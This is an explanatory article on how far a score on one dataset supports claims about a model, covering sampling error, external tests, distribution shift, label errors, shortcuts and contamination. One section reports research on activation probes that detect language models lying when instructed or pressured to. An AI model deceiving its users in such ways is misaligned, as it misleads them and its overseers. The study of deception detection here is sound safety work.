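# Can results on a single dataset support claims about model quality?

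## What does a score on one dataset tell us?

In machine learning, a dataset is a fixed collection of examples with reference answers, gathered and labelled by one procedure. Researchers train a model on some of the examples, then test it on the rest and count how often its answers match the reference answers. This score is the usual evidence that a model is good. In many specialised fields, such as medical imaging or lie detection, it comes from a single dataset, either because no other exists or because nobody used one. How well such a score supports a claim depends on what is being claimed, and people make very different claims based on the same score.

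In an invented example, a hospital publishes 2,000 chest scans, half of them from patients with a rare lung disease, and its radiologists mark each scan as diseased or healthy. No other public dataset of scans exists for this disease. A research team trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes, here diseased and healthy) on 1,600 of the scans and tests it on the remaining 400, of which 200 show the disease. The classifier gets 340 right, or 85%. The team reports that its model detects the disease with 85% accuracy.

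### The terms

A data source is where and how somebody obtained the examples, such as a hospital, a website, a recording device or a team of annotators. The lung dataset has only one source, but a dataset can have several, for example if three hospitals pool their scans under one labelling procedure.

A model is one trained system. A method is the procedure that produces models, and running it again on new data produces a different model. The two are easy to confuse because papers often give them the same name.

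The team ran an internal test, which used held-out examples from the same dataset as the training data. An external test uses a dataset from a source that supplied no data for training or tuning (adjusting a model's settings by trial and error). Nobody can test the lung classifier externally until a second hospital supplies scans.

Accuracy is a poor score when the classes are very unequal in size. If 5 scans in 100 showed the disease, a program that called every scan healthy would be 95% accurate. Medical papers therefore often report the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does calling every scan healthy, because neither can tell the two groups apart. Perfect separation gives 1.0.

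A benchmark is one or more datasets with a task, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) includes in its definition that a community of researchers has adopted the benchmark as a shared way to compare methods. The 400 lung scans would become a benchmark if other teams began to report their accuracy on them.

Shared test sets owe much to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. From 1987 it organised most of its speech and language research around "common tasks", at first to guard against fraud, according to a conference abstract from AAAS (2011). The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), lists the ingredients of this common task framework as public training data, competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they cannot see. The US standards institute NIST refereed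 DARPA's machine translation contests and has opened a new programme that tests AI models on hidden data in much the same way (NIST, 2026).

### From the test examples to new ones

Nobody cares about those particular 400 scans, whose correct labels the radiologists already know. The score matters as an estimate of something else, and the standard theory is precise about what. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for a test scan, $y_i$ for its reference label, and $\ell$ for a rule that gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The empirical error is the average over the $n$ test examples:

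$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For the lung classifier this is 60/400, or 0.15. The expected error is the average over the whole distribution that the test examples came from:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are a scan and its label, drawn at random from that distribution. The expected error is the error the team would measure if it could test on endless further scans of the same kind. The generalisation inference is the step from the empirical error to the expected error.

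In the philosophical study *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025, revised 2026) set out three conditions that together are enough to justify drawing conclusions about a model from its score on one dataset: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

Independence from the model fails most plainly when test scans leak into the training set. It can also fail gradually as teams reuse the same test set. Suppose twenty teams submit classifiers that all have an expected accuracy of exactly 85%, and that their errors are unrelated. By luck alone, the best of the twenty would score about 88% on these 400 scans, and that is the result that gets published. If the teams then use the ranking to adjust their next models, those models begin to depend on the test scans. According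 to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the inference can still hold under some dependence, but the guaranteed margin of error may become much wider, and a reliable estimate then needs a larger test set.

The requirement of one common distribution is odd because the scans came from patients who fell ill and went to the hospital, not from draws from a distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles the same difficulty for language-model tests by supposing that the questions in a test are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. For the lung dataset, the super-population would be all the scans that this hospital might have collected with its own patients, scanner and radiologists. No one can check such an assumption directly, and Freiesleben and Zezulka regard it mainly as a guide for collecting data and as a limit on the population that the estimate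 covers. Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough, such as random sampling from a real, finite population or, for data that arrive over time, a stable statistical pattern.

How many examples are enough depends on how exact the claim has to be, and this part of the problem has a formula. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers on $n$ independent examples, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed score and the expected one) is

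$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.85$ and $n = 400$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1275/400} \approx 0.018$, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, from 81.5% to 88.5%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many scans.

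The margin of error may be larger than this. If the team wants to know what share of diseased scans the classifier catches, only the 200 diseased ones count, and a score of 85% on those has a margin of about 5 points. Or the 400 scans may come from only 100 patients, four scans each. In the extreme case where the classifier gets all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the team has 100 independent observations and the margin is 7 points. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage of text. The standard error that accounts for this grouping was about three times the one that treats every question as independent.

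The standard error formula fails on very small test sets. It gives a classifier that gets 20 out of 20 right a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true accuracy and checked how often the usual interval contained it. With 100 examples, the "95%" interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well on small samples. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. The choice of interval hardly matters for the 400 lung scans, where the Wilson interval runs from 81.2% to 88.2%, but it does matter for diseases so rare that a test set holds only a few dozen cases.

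The word "accuracy" is ambiguous. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. In its data on language models, the intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from sampling the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions even when the evidence that they differ across the larger population is weak.

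Generalised accuracy is accuracy on *similar* questions. The interval from 81.5% to 88.5% applies to new scans from the same hospital, collected and labelled in the same way. It does not apply to a second hospital, where the scanner, the patients and the radiologists' habits may all be different, because the formula uses only $p$ and $n$, and neither carries information about other sources. Readers can easily mistake the 3.5 points for the full uncertainty about how the classifier will do in practice.

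### From one dataset to the task

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their account of the remaining steps from educational testing, where examiners have long had to justify what they infer about a pupil from a test score. They adopt the testing theorist Michael Kane's version, in which validity is a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test. Researchers therefore can't judge whether the lung dataset is "valid" until they specify what they want to infer from it. They then list the conditions under which that inference would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and limit the claim to what the evidence supports.

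They break large inferences into smaller ones. Four of these matter for a claim about model quality.

| Step | From | To | Conditions that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Score on the test examples | Expected score on further examples drawn in the same way | Test data independent of the model; independent draws from one distribution; enough of them |
| Extrapolation | Expected score on one dataset | Score on other datasets for the same task | Performance holds up across related problems and data distributions; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
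| Conceptualisation | Performance across datasets | Performance on the task as people understand it | The learning problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | Performance on the task | A rule for using the model | The rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful wider effects |

(Their full list has a fifth step, for the claim that a low score marks the limit of what anyone could predict, which arose over the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to forecast the lives of teenagers.)

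For the lung classifier, extrapolation means applying the result to scans from other hospitals, and conceptualisation means treating it as evidence of "detecting the disease" as a doctor would mean it. Extrapolation is supported mainly by measurements, most obviously a test on another dataset, while conceptualisation is supported mainly by argument. A lung specialist could object that the real difficulty is telling this disease from three others that resemble it, which a choice between "diseased" and "healthy" doesn't test. More datasets with the same two labels would not answer her objection, but she can raise it, and the team can investigate it, with only one dataset. A single dataset from one source does, however, leave extrapolation without direct evidence, because every observation in it comes from the same place.

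The conditions in the table are sufficient, but Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that they need not be necessary. A failed condition removes one way to support a claim without showing that the claim is false, so the lung classifier may well work everywhere. Kane's comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, which no one can cross if one span gives way, is therefore slightly too harsh on the researcher. Freiesleben and Zezulka also concede that the procedure is demanding and that even stating the intended inference can be hard. Still, most people who read a benchmark score take the extrapolation step without noticing it. According to *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, researchers and practitioners expect, or hope, that a model that does well on one dataset for a task will do well on others, but new methods often disappoint them.

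In language research, Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, draws a similar distinction between a task and the dataset that stands in for it. In his terms, people can describe a task intensionally, in words ("describe what is in this picture"), or extensionally, through examples. A dataset is an extensional description, and it may be a bad sample of the task even when every label is correct. His example is a set of accurately captioned pictures that all show giraffes. A model trained on it may have learned to describe only giraffes, rather than images in general. Checking the labels would not reveal this problem, so someone also has to argue that the examples represent the task.

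An experiment can sometimes show that a good score on a dataset does not demonstrate the ability the dataset was meant to test. Schlangen recalls the first large dataset for visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it. Other researchers soon found that models did competitively well without the pictures. The dataset had seemed to exemplify a task that needs vision, but it could largely be modelled without it, so the community built a replacement with less of this bias.

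Researchers can support the claim that they have modelled the task, and not merely the dataset, by arguing convincingly that the dataset represents the task faithfully. Schlangen thinks a second dataset that turns the same task into examples in a different way gives further support, and he derives two predictions about it. The same learning algorithm should be able to learn the new dataset and, more importantly, the model trained on the old dataset should do well on the new one.

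In the terms used above, retraining on the second dataset tests the method, and running the old model on it unchanged tests the model. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a second hospital releases scans, and the team uses its method to train a new model on them. The new model again reaches 85%, while the original model reaches only 65% on the same scans. The method is good at learning from whatever scans it is given, but what the original model learned was partly specific to the first hospital. What the new model learned may likewise be partly specific to the second hospital.

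In 2020, when researchers typically trained a language model on each benchmark before testing it there, Schlangen concluded that a benchmark score measures how well an algorithm can learn from a dataset, not what a finished system can do. The same is still true of the lung classifier and most specialised models. Researchers now often test general-purpose language models without first training them on the benchmark, which makes the test more like an ordinary exam but does not make its questions more representative of the task.

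### Four claims from one number

A reader of the lung paper might conclude that the classifier is right 85% of the time, that it is better than a rival classifier, that the team's method is better than other methods, or that hospitals should use the classifier. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

The absolute score is the most sensitive to a change of source. It changes with anything that makes scans harder or easier to read, or that affects how radiologists assign the reference labels. The three generalisation conditions support 85% as an estimate for further scans from the first hospital, with a margin of 3.5 points. The 400 scans can't be used to calculate a margin for scans in general.

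A ranking can hold on new data even if the scores do not. If scans from the second hospital are harder for every model, all the scores may drop while the order stays the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka judge that this is roughly what happened with ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classification. But rankings are also subject to sampling error. Suppose a rival classifier scores 82% on the same 400 scans. If the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the 3-point lead has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to +8. Miller recommends comparing the two models scan by scan instead. Models tend to do badly on the same examples, and this comparison removes that shared variation. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the interval runs from −0.6 to +6.6. The interval still includes zero, so the lead could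 be due to chance even at the hospital that supplied the data.

A claim that one method is better than another is about the training procedures, and a single trained model is only one result of such a procedure. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the starting values of a neural network, so running the same procedure twice gives somewhat different scores. A fair comparison needs several runs of each method and similar effort in tuning them. With such a comparison, one dataset can support the claim that a method produces better models *for this learning problem*, which Freiesleben and Zezulka count among the legitimate uses of the generalisation inference. The claim that the method is better for lung scans, or for medical images, is an extrapolation, and testing it requires retraining the competing methods on other datasets.

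Fitness for use is a different claim, because it depends on what people will do with the answers. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of diseased scans and 85% of healthy ones, and that this holds everywhere. In a specialist clinic where half the referred patients have the disease, a positive result would be correct 85% of the time. If the classifier were used to screen 100,000 people of whom 100 were ill, it would flag 85 of the ill and 14,985 of the healthy, so about one flagged person in 177 would have the disease. The score is the same in both places, but it could be good enough to act on only in the clinic. Even there, that depends on the harm of a missed case, the accuracy of the doctors who do the work now, and whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients.

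Saying that a model is fit for use can also be the more modest claim. If the hospital that published the scans wants to use the classifier on its own patients, the result has to hold only there, not at other hospitals. That requires the hospital's future patients, scanner and labelling to stay similar to those in the dataset, and the hospital can monitor them for changes.

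## Why does a model perform differently on data from another source?

Computer vision researchers ran into this problem early, because by 2011 they had a dozen well-known image datasets for much the same purpose. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The creators of most of these datasets had tried to sample the visual world as widely as possible, so the photographs should have been hard to tell apart. Even with images cropped to show only cars, a classifier identified the right dataset out of five 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Cars in one dataset tended to be seen from the side, and another dataset had many racing cars.

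They then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. They measured average precision, which reaches 100 when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own datasets and 27.5 on the others.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes. People who build datasets choose certain kinds of image, photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways, and labellers use category names differently. The negative examples, which are pictures without the object, are also an unrepresentative sample, and they thought researchers neglected this cause most. To test it, they kept each dataset's own cars and people but took the negative examples from all six datasets. Performance fell by 20% on three of the datasets.

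A classifier that can name the dataset an image came from proves only that the datasets differ in some way, and that difference may have no bearing on the task. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, found that a neural network could name an image's source among three huge web collections with 84.7% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of this ability to image resolution. The images' original sizes differ between collections, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content alone, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. However, their grouping could miss fine differences in content, and they studied only web images.

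A distribution shift is a difference between two sources in their inputs, their labels or the relation between the two. In symbols, the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

A new scanner changes $P(X)$, the mix of inputs. A hospital with more sick patients has a different $P(Y)$, the proportions of the classes. A radiologist with stricter criteria changes $P(Y \mid X)$, because the same scan gets a different label. Moving to a new hospital usually changes all three at once, so a lower score alone does not show the cause.

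### Different inputs

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network architectures on each of four public X-ray datasets. MIMIC-CXR comes from intensive-care patients in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from a US government research hospital in Maryland, and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. They mapped the labels onto six shared ones (five findings and "no finding") and used only images taken from one viewing angle, which removed a known difference. Averaging their AUCs over the seven architectures gives this grid:

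| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The internal test results are on the diagonal, and all the external results are lower, some of them close to chance. Geographic distance is a poor predictor of how well a model will transfer between two sources. Models transferred fairly well between Maryland and Spain but badly between Boston and Stanford.

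Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the drop in performance depends more on the pair of datasets than on the architecture. That is true on average, but architecture can matter a great deal for a single pair. Models trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest had AUCs from 0.54 to 0.88. Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed throughout, so some of that spread may be due to chance in training.

Images from different datasets differ enough that a network given only the pixels could identify the dataset each came from almost every time. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to scanner hardware, image processing and text markers printed on the films, though they did not separate the effects of these factors.

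There is better evidence about the effect of differences between patients, because three of the datasets record age. A model trained on ChestX-ray14 reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out patients aged 40 to 64 but only 0.61 on those over 65. Patients over 65 account for 12% of the images in ChestX-ray14 and 63% of those in PadChest. An older population would therefore probably lower this model's score even if the scanner and the labelling stayed the same.

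Text from different sources can differ in genre. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets for detecting AI-written text. Much of the human writing in PAN is fiction, and the human texts average about 700 words. The human texts in COLING come from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit and average 260 words. A feature such as vocabulary size will therefore differ considerably between the two datasets, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

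### Different proportions of each class

In the chest X-ray study, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) made up about one in ten of the CheXpert labels and one in 430 of the PadChest labels. A model learns these proportions during training and tends to predict the more common labels.

In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained a network on ExpW, a dataset of face photographs with a great many neutral expressions. The network reached 73% accuracy on ExpW but 42% on another dataset, AffectNet, where it labelled too many faces neutral and did worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest emotions in ExpW.

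A change in the proportion of positive cases affects some measures more than others. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so a change in the proportion does not in itself affect it. Accuracy does change, and so does the share of flagged cases that are real, as in the earlier example of the lung classifier used for screening.

Comparing the AUC with a measure that depends on a threshold can help show whether the fault lies in the threshold or in how the model ranks the scans. Rafferty and Rajan set each model's threshold (the score above which it reports a finding) on the dataset it was trained on and kept it unchanged for the others. On MIMIC-CXR, one network trained on ChestX-ray14 caught 99.9% of the positives but cleared only 0.1% of the negatives, so it flagged almost every scan. Its AUC was 0.66, which is poor but means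 the network still ranked the scans somewhat better than chance. The old threshold made almost no use of that ranking. A hospital with some labelled scans of its own could reset the threshold, but doing so would not improve the ranking.

### Different labelling rules, and wrong labels

The labels in large X-ray datasets mostly come from programs that read the radiologists' reports, and these programs make mistakes. One report in MIMIC-CXR included the phrase "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the image as pneumonia.

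Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. They agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels, depending on the dataset and the radiologist. The sample had 20 images for each of the six labels, however rare the label was, so these figures don't give the overall error rate. Agreement was 75% to 85% for "no finding" and 15% to 45% for pneumonia. The radiologists also disagreed with each other about a fifth of the images, so some of the disagreement with the labels reflects how hard X-rays are to read. But for 64 of 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the original report supported the radiologists' view, so many of the errors evidently arose when the reports were converted into labels.

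An internal test is bad at exposing such errors. If the program regularly mistakes a certain phrase for a sign of pneumonia, it mislabels both training and test images, and a model that reproduces the mistake is scored as correct.

Label errors can't be the whole explanation for the poor transfer, though. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert got their labels from the same program, and models moved between them badly. ChestX-ray14 and PadChest used different programs and gave the best transfer in the grid. (The same program may still make different errors at two hospitals whose radiologists write differently.)

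An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. If it was trained on one dataset, its correct answers may be marked wrong on another that uses different names for the same things. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect of labels directly in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained the same type of detector on two datasets of everyday scenes, COCO and Objects365, and two of street driving, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They then tested every detector on every dataset and scored only the labels that the training and test datasets share.

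Performance still fell sharply for many pairs. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on both finding objects and naming them correctly. On COCO, a detector trained on COCO scored 0.376, while one trained on Cityscapes scored 0.015. Chakraborty and colleagues then accepted near-synonyms by converting each predicted name to the most similar name in the target dataset. This raised scores by 0.012 to 0.036, with the Cityscapes detector reaching only 0.030. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain little of the drop.

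Even after label names are matched, differences in how the images look may not explain all of the remaining drop in performance, because two datasets can use the same word under different rules. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (Canoski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its datasets share the names of vine diseases, but in some the boxes enclose a patch of symptoms and in others the whole leaf. A detector that finds every patch would fail if it were scored against boxes around whole leaves.

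### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no reliable connection to the task. For example, intensive-care X-rays often show chest drains. Patients with drains are more likely to have certain lung conditions, so a model can score well by detecting the drain. It would do badly on untreated patients, the ones a diagnosis would help. Testing on held-out patients from the same dataset would not reveal this problem, because they have drains too.

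A hospital's signature in its images gives a model a shortcut only if the signature varies with the label. A network's ability to identify the hospital is often taken as evidence of shortcuts, but it is not enough on its own. Rafferty and Rajan trained each of their diagnostic models on one dataset. If every image in a dataset carries the same hospital's signature, the signature cannot help a model separate sick patients from healthy ones. Adding a second source can create a shortcut that neither source had alone. Suppose a team pools scans from two hospitals of equal size, and 80% of patients are ill at the first and 20% at the second. A model that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs would be right 80% of the time, and an internal test on the pooled scans would show the same accuracy.

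Pudasaini and colleagues looked for shortcuts by examining which features of a text their detectors relied on. The detectors used 30 measurable features, and a technique called SHAP attributed a share of each prediction to each feature. On COLING, the number of paragraphs had the most influence. The AI-written texts that the detector caught had a median of one paragraph, while the human-written texts that it correctly passed had a median of 17. It wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written texts, and these also had a median of one paragraph.

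Paragraph breaks are formatting, which anyone can change without changing who wrote the words. On PAN, the most important feature was instead the variety of parts of speech. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned features of the datasets rather than signs of machine authorship. The reliance on paragraph count supports this conclusion well. The change in the most important feature is weaker evidence, since a valid cue could also matter more in fiction than in encyclopaedia articles. A more direct test would change only the suspected feature, for instance by removing the paragraph breaks from human-written essays and counting how many verdicts change.

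### Easier and harder examples

Sometimes a model scores lower on new data only because the examples are harder. The builders of Caltech-101, one of the datasets in the 2011 comparison, collected pictures through Google and cleaned them by hand. The resulting images mostly show a single object in the centre of the frame. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on it and averaged 26.7 on the other datasets. Four of the five classifiers trained on those other datasets also did better on Caltech-101 than on any other dataset they weren't trained on. Canoski and colleagues likewise report near-perfect results on several datasets of vine leaves, typically photographed against plain backgrounds. They also found exact copies of images in supposedly separate datasets, so a test on those copies isn't external.

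If a second dataset is easier than the one a model was trained on, the model can score higher on it and still do worse than a model trained on that second dataset. Jamróz and colleagues trained a network on AffectNet, where it reached 67% accuracy, and it then scored 75% on RAF-DB. The same architecture reaches 92% on RAF-DB when trained there.

That comparison can be made general. Write $S_{A \to B}$ for the score of a model trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$. The drop from home to away then splits into two parts:

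$$S_{A \to A} - S_{A \to B} = \big(S_{A \to A} - S_{B \to B}\big) + \big(S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B}\big)$$

The first bracket is how much harder $B$ is than $A$ for this method when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. The second is the transfer gap, the performance lost by training on $A$ instead of $B$. The split is rough, because shortcuts in $B$ or a larger training set may raise $S_{B \to B}$.

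It changes how to interpret the AI-text results. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the classifier flags.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
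| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

Detectors trained on PAN score 19 to 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN, while detectors trained on COLING do about as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that either COLING's variety makes detectors trained on it more robust or COLING is a harder test.

The scores of detectors trained and tested on the same dataset suggest that performance falls from PAN to COLING mainly because COLING is harder. The support vector machine trained on PAN scores almost 21 points lower on COLING than on PAN, but training it on COLING would have raised its COLING score by only 0.2 points. Logistic regression does slightly worse on COLING when trained there than when trained on PAN. Only XGBoost and the random forest clearly lose from being trained on PAN instead of COLING,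 by 11 and 5 points. From COLING to PAN, where the detectors seemed to transfer well, the loss from training on the other dataset is larger for all four classifiers, at 13 to 19 points, because detectors trained on PAN score much higher on PAN.

A program that labeled every text AI-written would have an F1 of about 77 on COLING and 78 on PAN, given the proportions of AI-written text in their validation sets. Most of the transferred scores are near or below those levels, and so are the scores of models trained and tested on COLING. These 30 features therefore barely work on COLING. Other methods may well do better there, since six competitors ranked above this one.

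The driving datasets show a different kind of asymmetry. The Cityscapes detector scored 0.025 on BDD100K, where a detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.298. The second score covers two more object classes, but that can hardly explain a twelvefold difference, so most of this failure is a transfer gap. The loss was much smaller in the opposite direction: the BDD100K detector scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, where the Cityscapes detector scored 0.402. BDD100K is far more varied than Cityscapes and includes night, rain and snow, so training on it probably covers most of what Cityscapes contains.

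### One label for several phenomena

Two datasets labelled "deceptive" can contain different behaviour. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to judge whether it is being deceptive. They trained a generic detector on plain factual statements, which the model processed once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be deceptive. They then tested the detector on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers.

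The deception detector's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across datasets. It was highest on a dataset whose instructions explicitly tell the model to lie, and lowest on one where the situation pressures the model to misstate facts it knows. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A team that tested on only one of these two datasets would have concluded either that the detector was nearly perfect or that the idea wasn't worth pursuing, depending on which dataset it had.

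The difficulty of the datasets does not explain this range. When Natarajan and colleagues trained detectors on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Deceptive answers were easy to tell from honest ones within almost every dataset, but the differences between them varied from one dataset to another. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company and answers a question truthfully. The generic detector flagged this answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may have responded to the departure from the role, while the label was based on whether the statement was true.

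They also trained 16 detectors for particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. Picking the best one for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the test data to pick. Stronger evidence is that the detector that came first on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. So particular detectors tend to work better on each dataset. This may not be because of the kind of deception, since the datasets also differ in topic and format. On artificial datasets that each focused on one kind of deception, the matching detector was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. The kinds seem to overlap, and the evidence that they are separate phenomena is mixed.

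For evaluation, the range from 0.374 to 0.984 matters more than the taxonomy. Given that range, a result on one such dataset supports claims about the situations in that dataset, but not the much wider claim "detects deception". Adding more examples of the same situation would not support the wider claim either.

### Language models that nobody trained on the dataset

A general-purpose language model's score depends on the dataset even when the model wasn't trained on it. Such a model has no source dataset whose quirks it could overfit, and no score on source data from which its performance could drop.

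One reason is contamination, which means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and would get a share $a$ of unseen ones right. Its expected score is

$$c + (1 - c)\,a$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $a = 0.70$ the score is 76%, and the model will not get the extra 6 points on new questions. Real contamination is seldom this clear-cut, because a model may have seen a paraphrase of the question, or a discussion of it without the answer. Outsiders usually can't check because they have no access to the training data.

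To test for contamination, researchers can write new questions by the same procedure and see whether the model's score falls, but the new questions may be harder. An older model whose training ended before either set was published cannot have memorised any of the questions, so its drop in score estimates the difference in difficulty. If the older model loses 2 points and the newer one loses 8, contamination is a likely explanation for the other 6, though the same questions may not be hard for both models.

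A model's score also depends on the form of the prompt. A benchmark may require a single letter as the answer, and its scoring program may mark a response wrong if an explanation comes first. If every question has the same form, the score reflects both the model's knowledge of the subject and its ability to handle that form. Researchers can separate the two without a second dataset by asking the same questions in several forms.

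Finally, benchmark writers decide how hard their questions are, and some remove questions that current models already answer correctly. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the writers remove 600 of those 800, the model scores 50% on the remaining 400, though its knowledge has not changed. A second model that also answered 800 correctly, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, would still score about 80% on the same 400 questions.

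## How much does performance change on a second dataset?

Published changes in performance on a second dataset range from a small gain to a drop almost to chance, sometimes for the same model on two different datasets. Two studies from late 2026 give enough detail to explain the changes they report, and systematic reviews help show how typical those changes are.

### Three glaucoma datasets, each tested on the others

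Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for signs of it in photographs of the back of the eye. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard image networks separately on each of three public datasets: ACRIMA (705 photographs from Valencia), RIM-ONE DL (485 from three Spanish hospitals) and ORIGA (650). They held back 15% of the training dataset for an internal test and used the other two datasets in full as external tests. They ran each combination of network and dataset with three random seeds, which changed both the data split and the random elements of training, for a total of 45 trained networks.

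The mean AUC was 0.913 on the internal tests and 0.702 on the external ones. Every architecture's mean AUC fell by at least 0.179. The drop was largest for networks trained on ACRIMA, from 0.998 to 0.681, while the AUC of those trained on ORIGA fell only from 0.808 to 0.750. In 6 of the 90 external tests, all with networks trained on ORIGA, the AUC was higher than on the internal test.

ORIGA therefore looks like the best dataset to train on. But its internal score was also the lowest, and the earlier split of a drop into a difference in difficulty and a transfer gap changes the picture. Applied to the averages over the five architectures, it gives:

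| Trained on | Tested on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Drop | Difference in difficulty | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | ORIGA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.106 |
| ACRIMA | RIM-ONE DL | 0.998 | 0.660 | 0.338 | 0.066 | 0.272 |
| ORIGA | ACRIMA | 0.808 | 0.742 | 0.066 | −0.190 | 0.256 |
| ORIGA | RIM-ONE DL | 0.808 | 0.758 | 0.050 | −0.124 | 0.174 |
| RIM-ONE DL | ACRIMA | 0.932 | 0.635 | 0.297 | −0.066 | 0.363 |
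| RIM-ONE DL | ORIGA | 0.932 | 0.716 | 0.216 | 0.124 | 0.092 |

Networks trained on ORIGA seem to lose little on the other two datasets because those datasets are easier. Networks trained on the easier datasets scored 0.17 to 0.26 higher on them than the ORIGA-trained networks did. The average transfer gap is similar for all three training sources, between 0.19 and 0.23. Differences in difficulty cancel out across the whole grid because each dataset is the source as often as it is the target. The mean drop of 0.211 therefore consists entirely of the transfer gap, whereas a drop between a single pair of datasets can also include a difference in difficulty.

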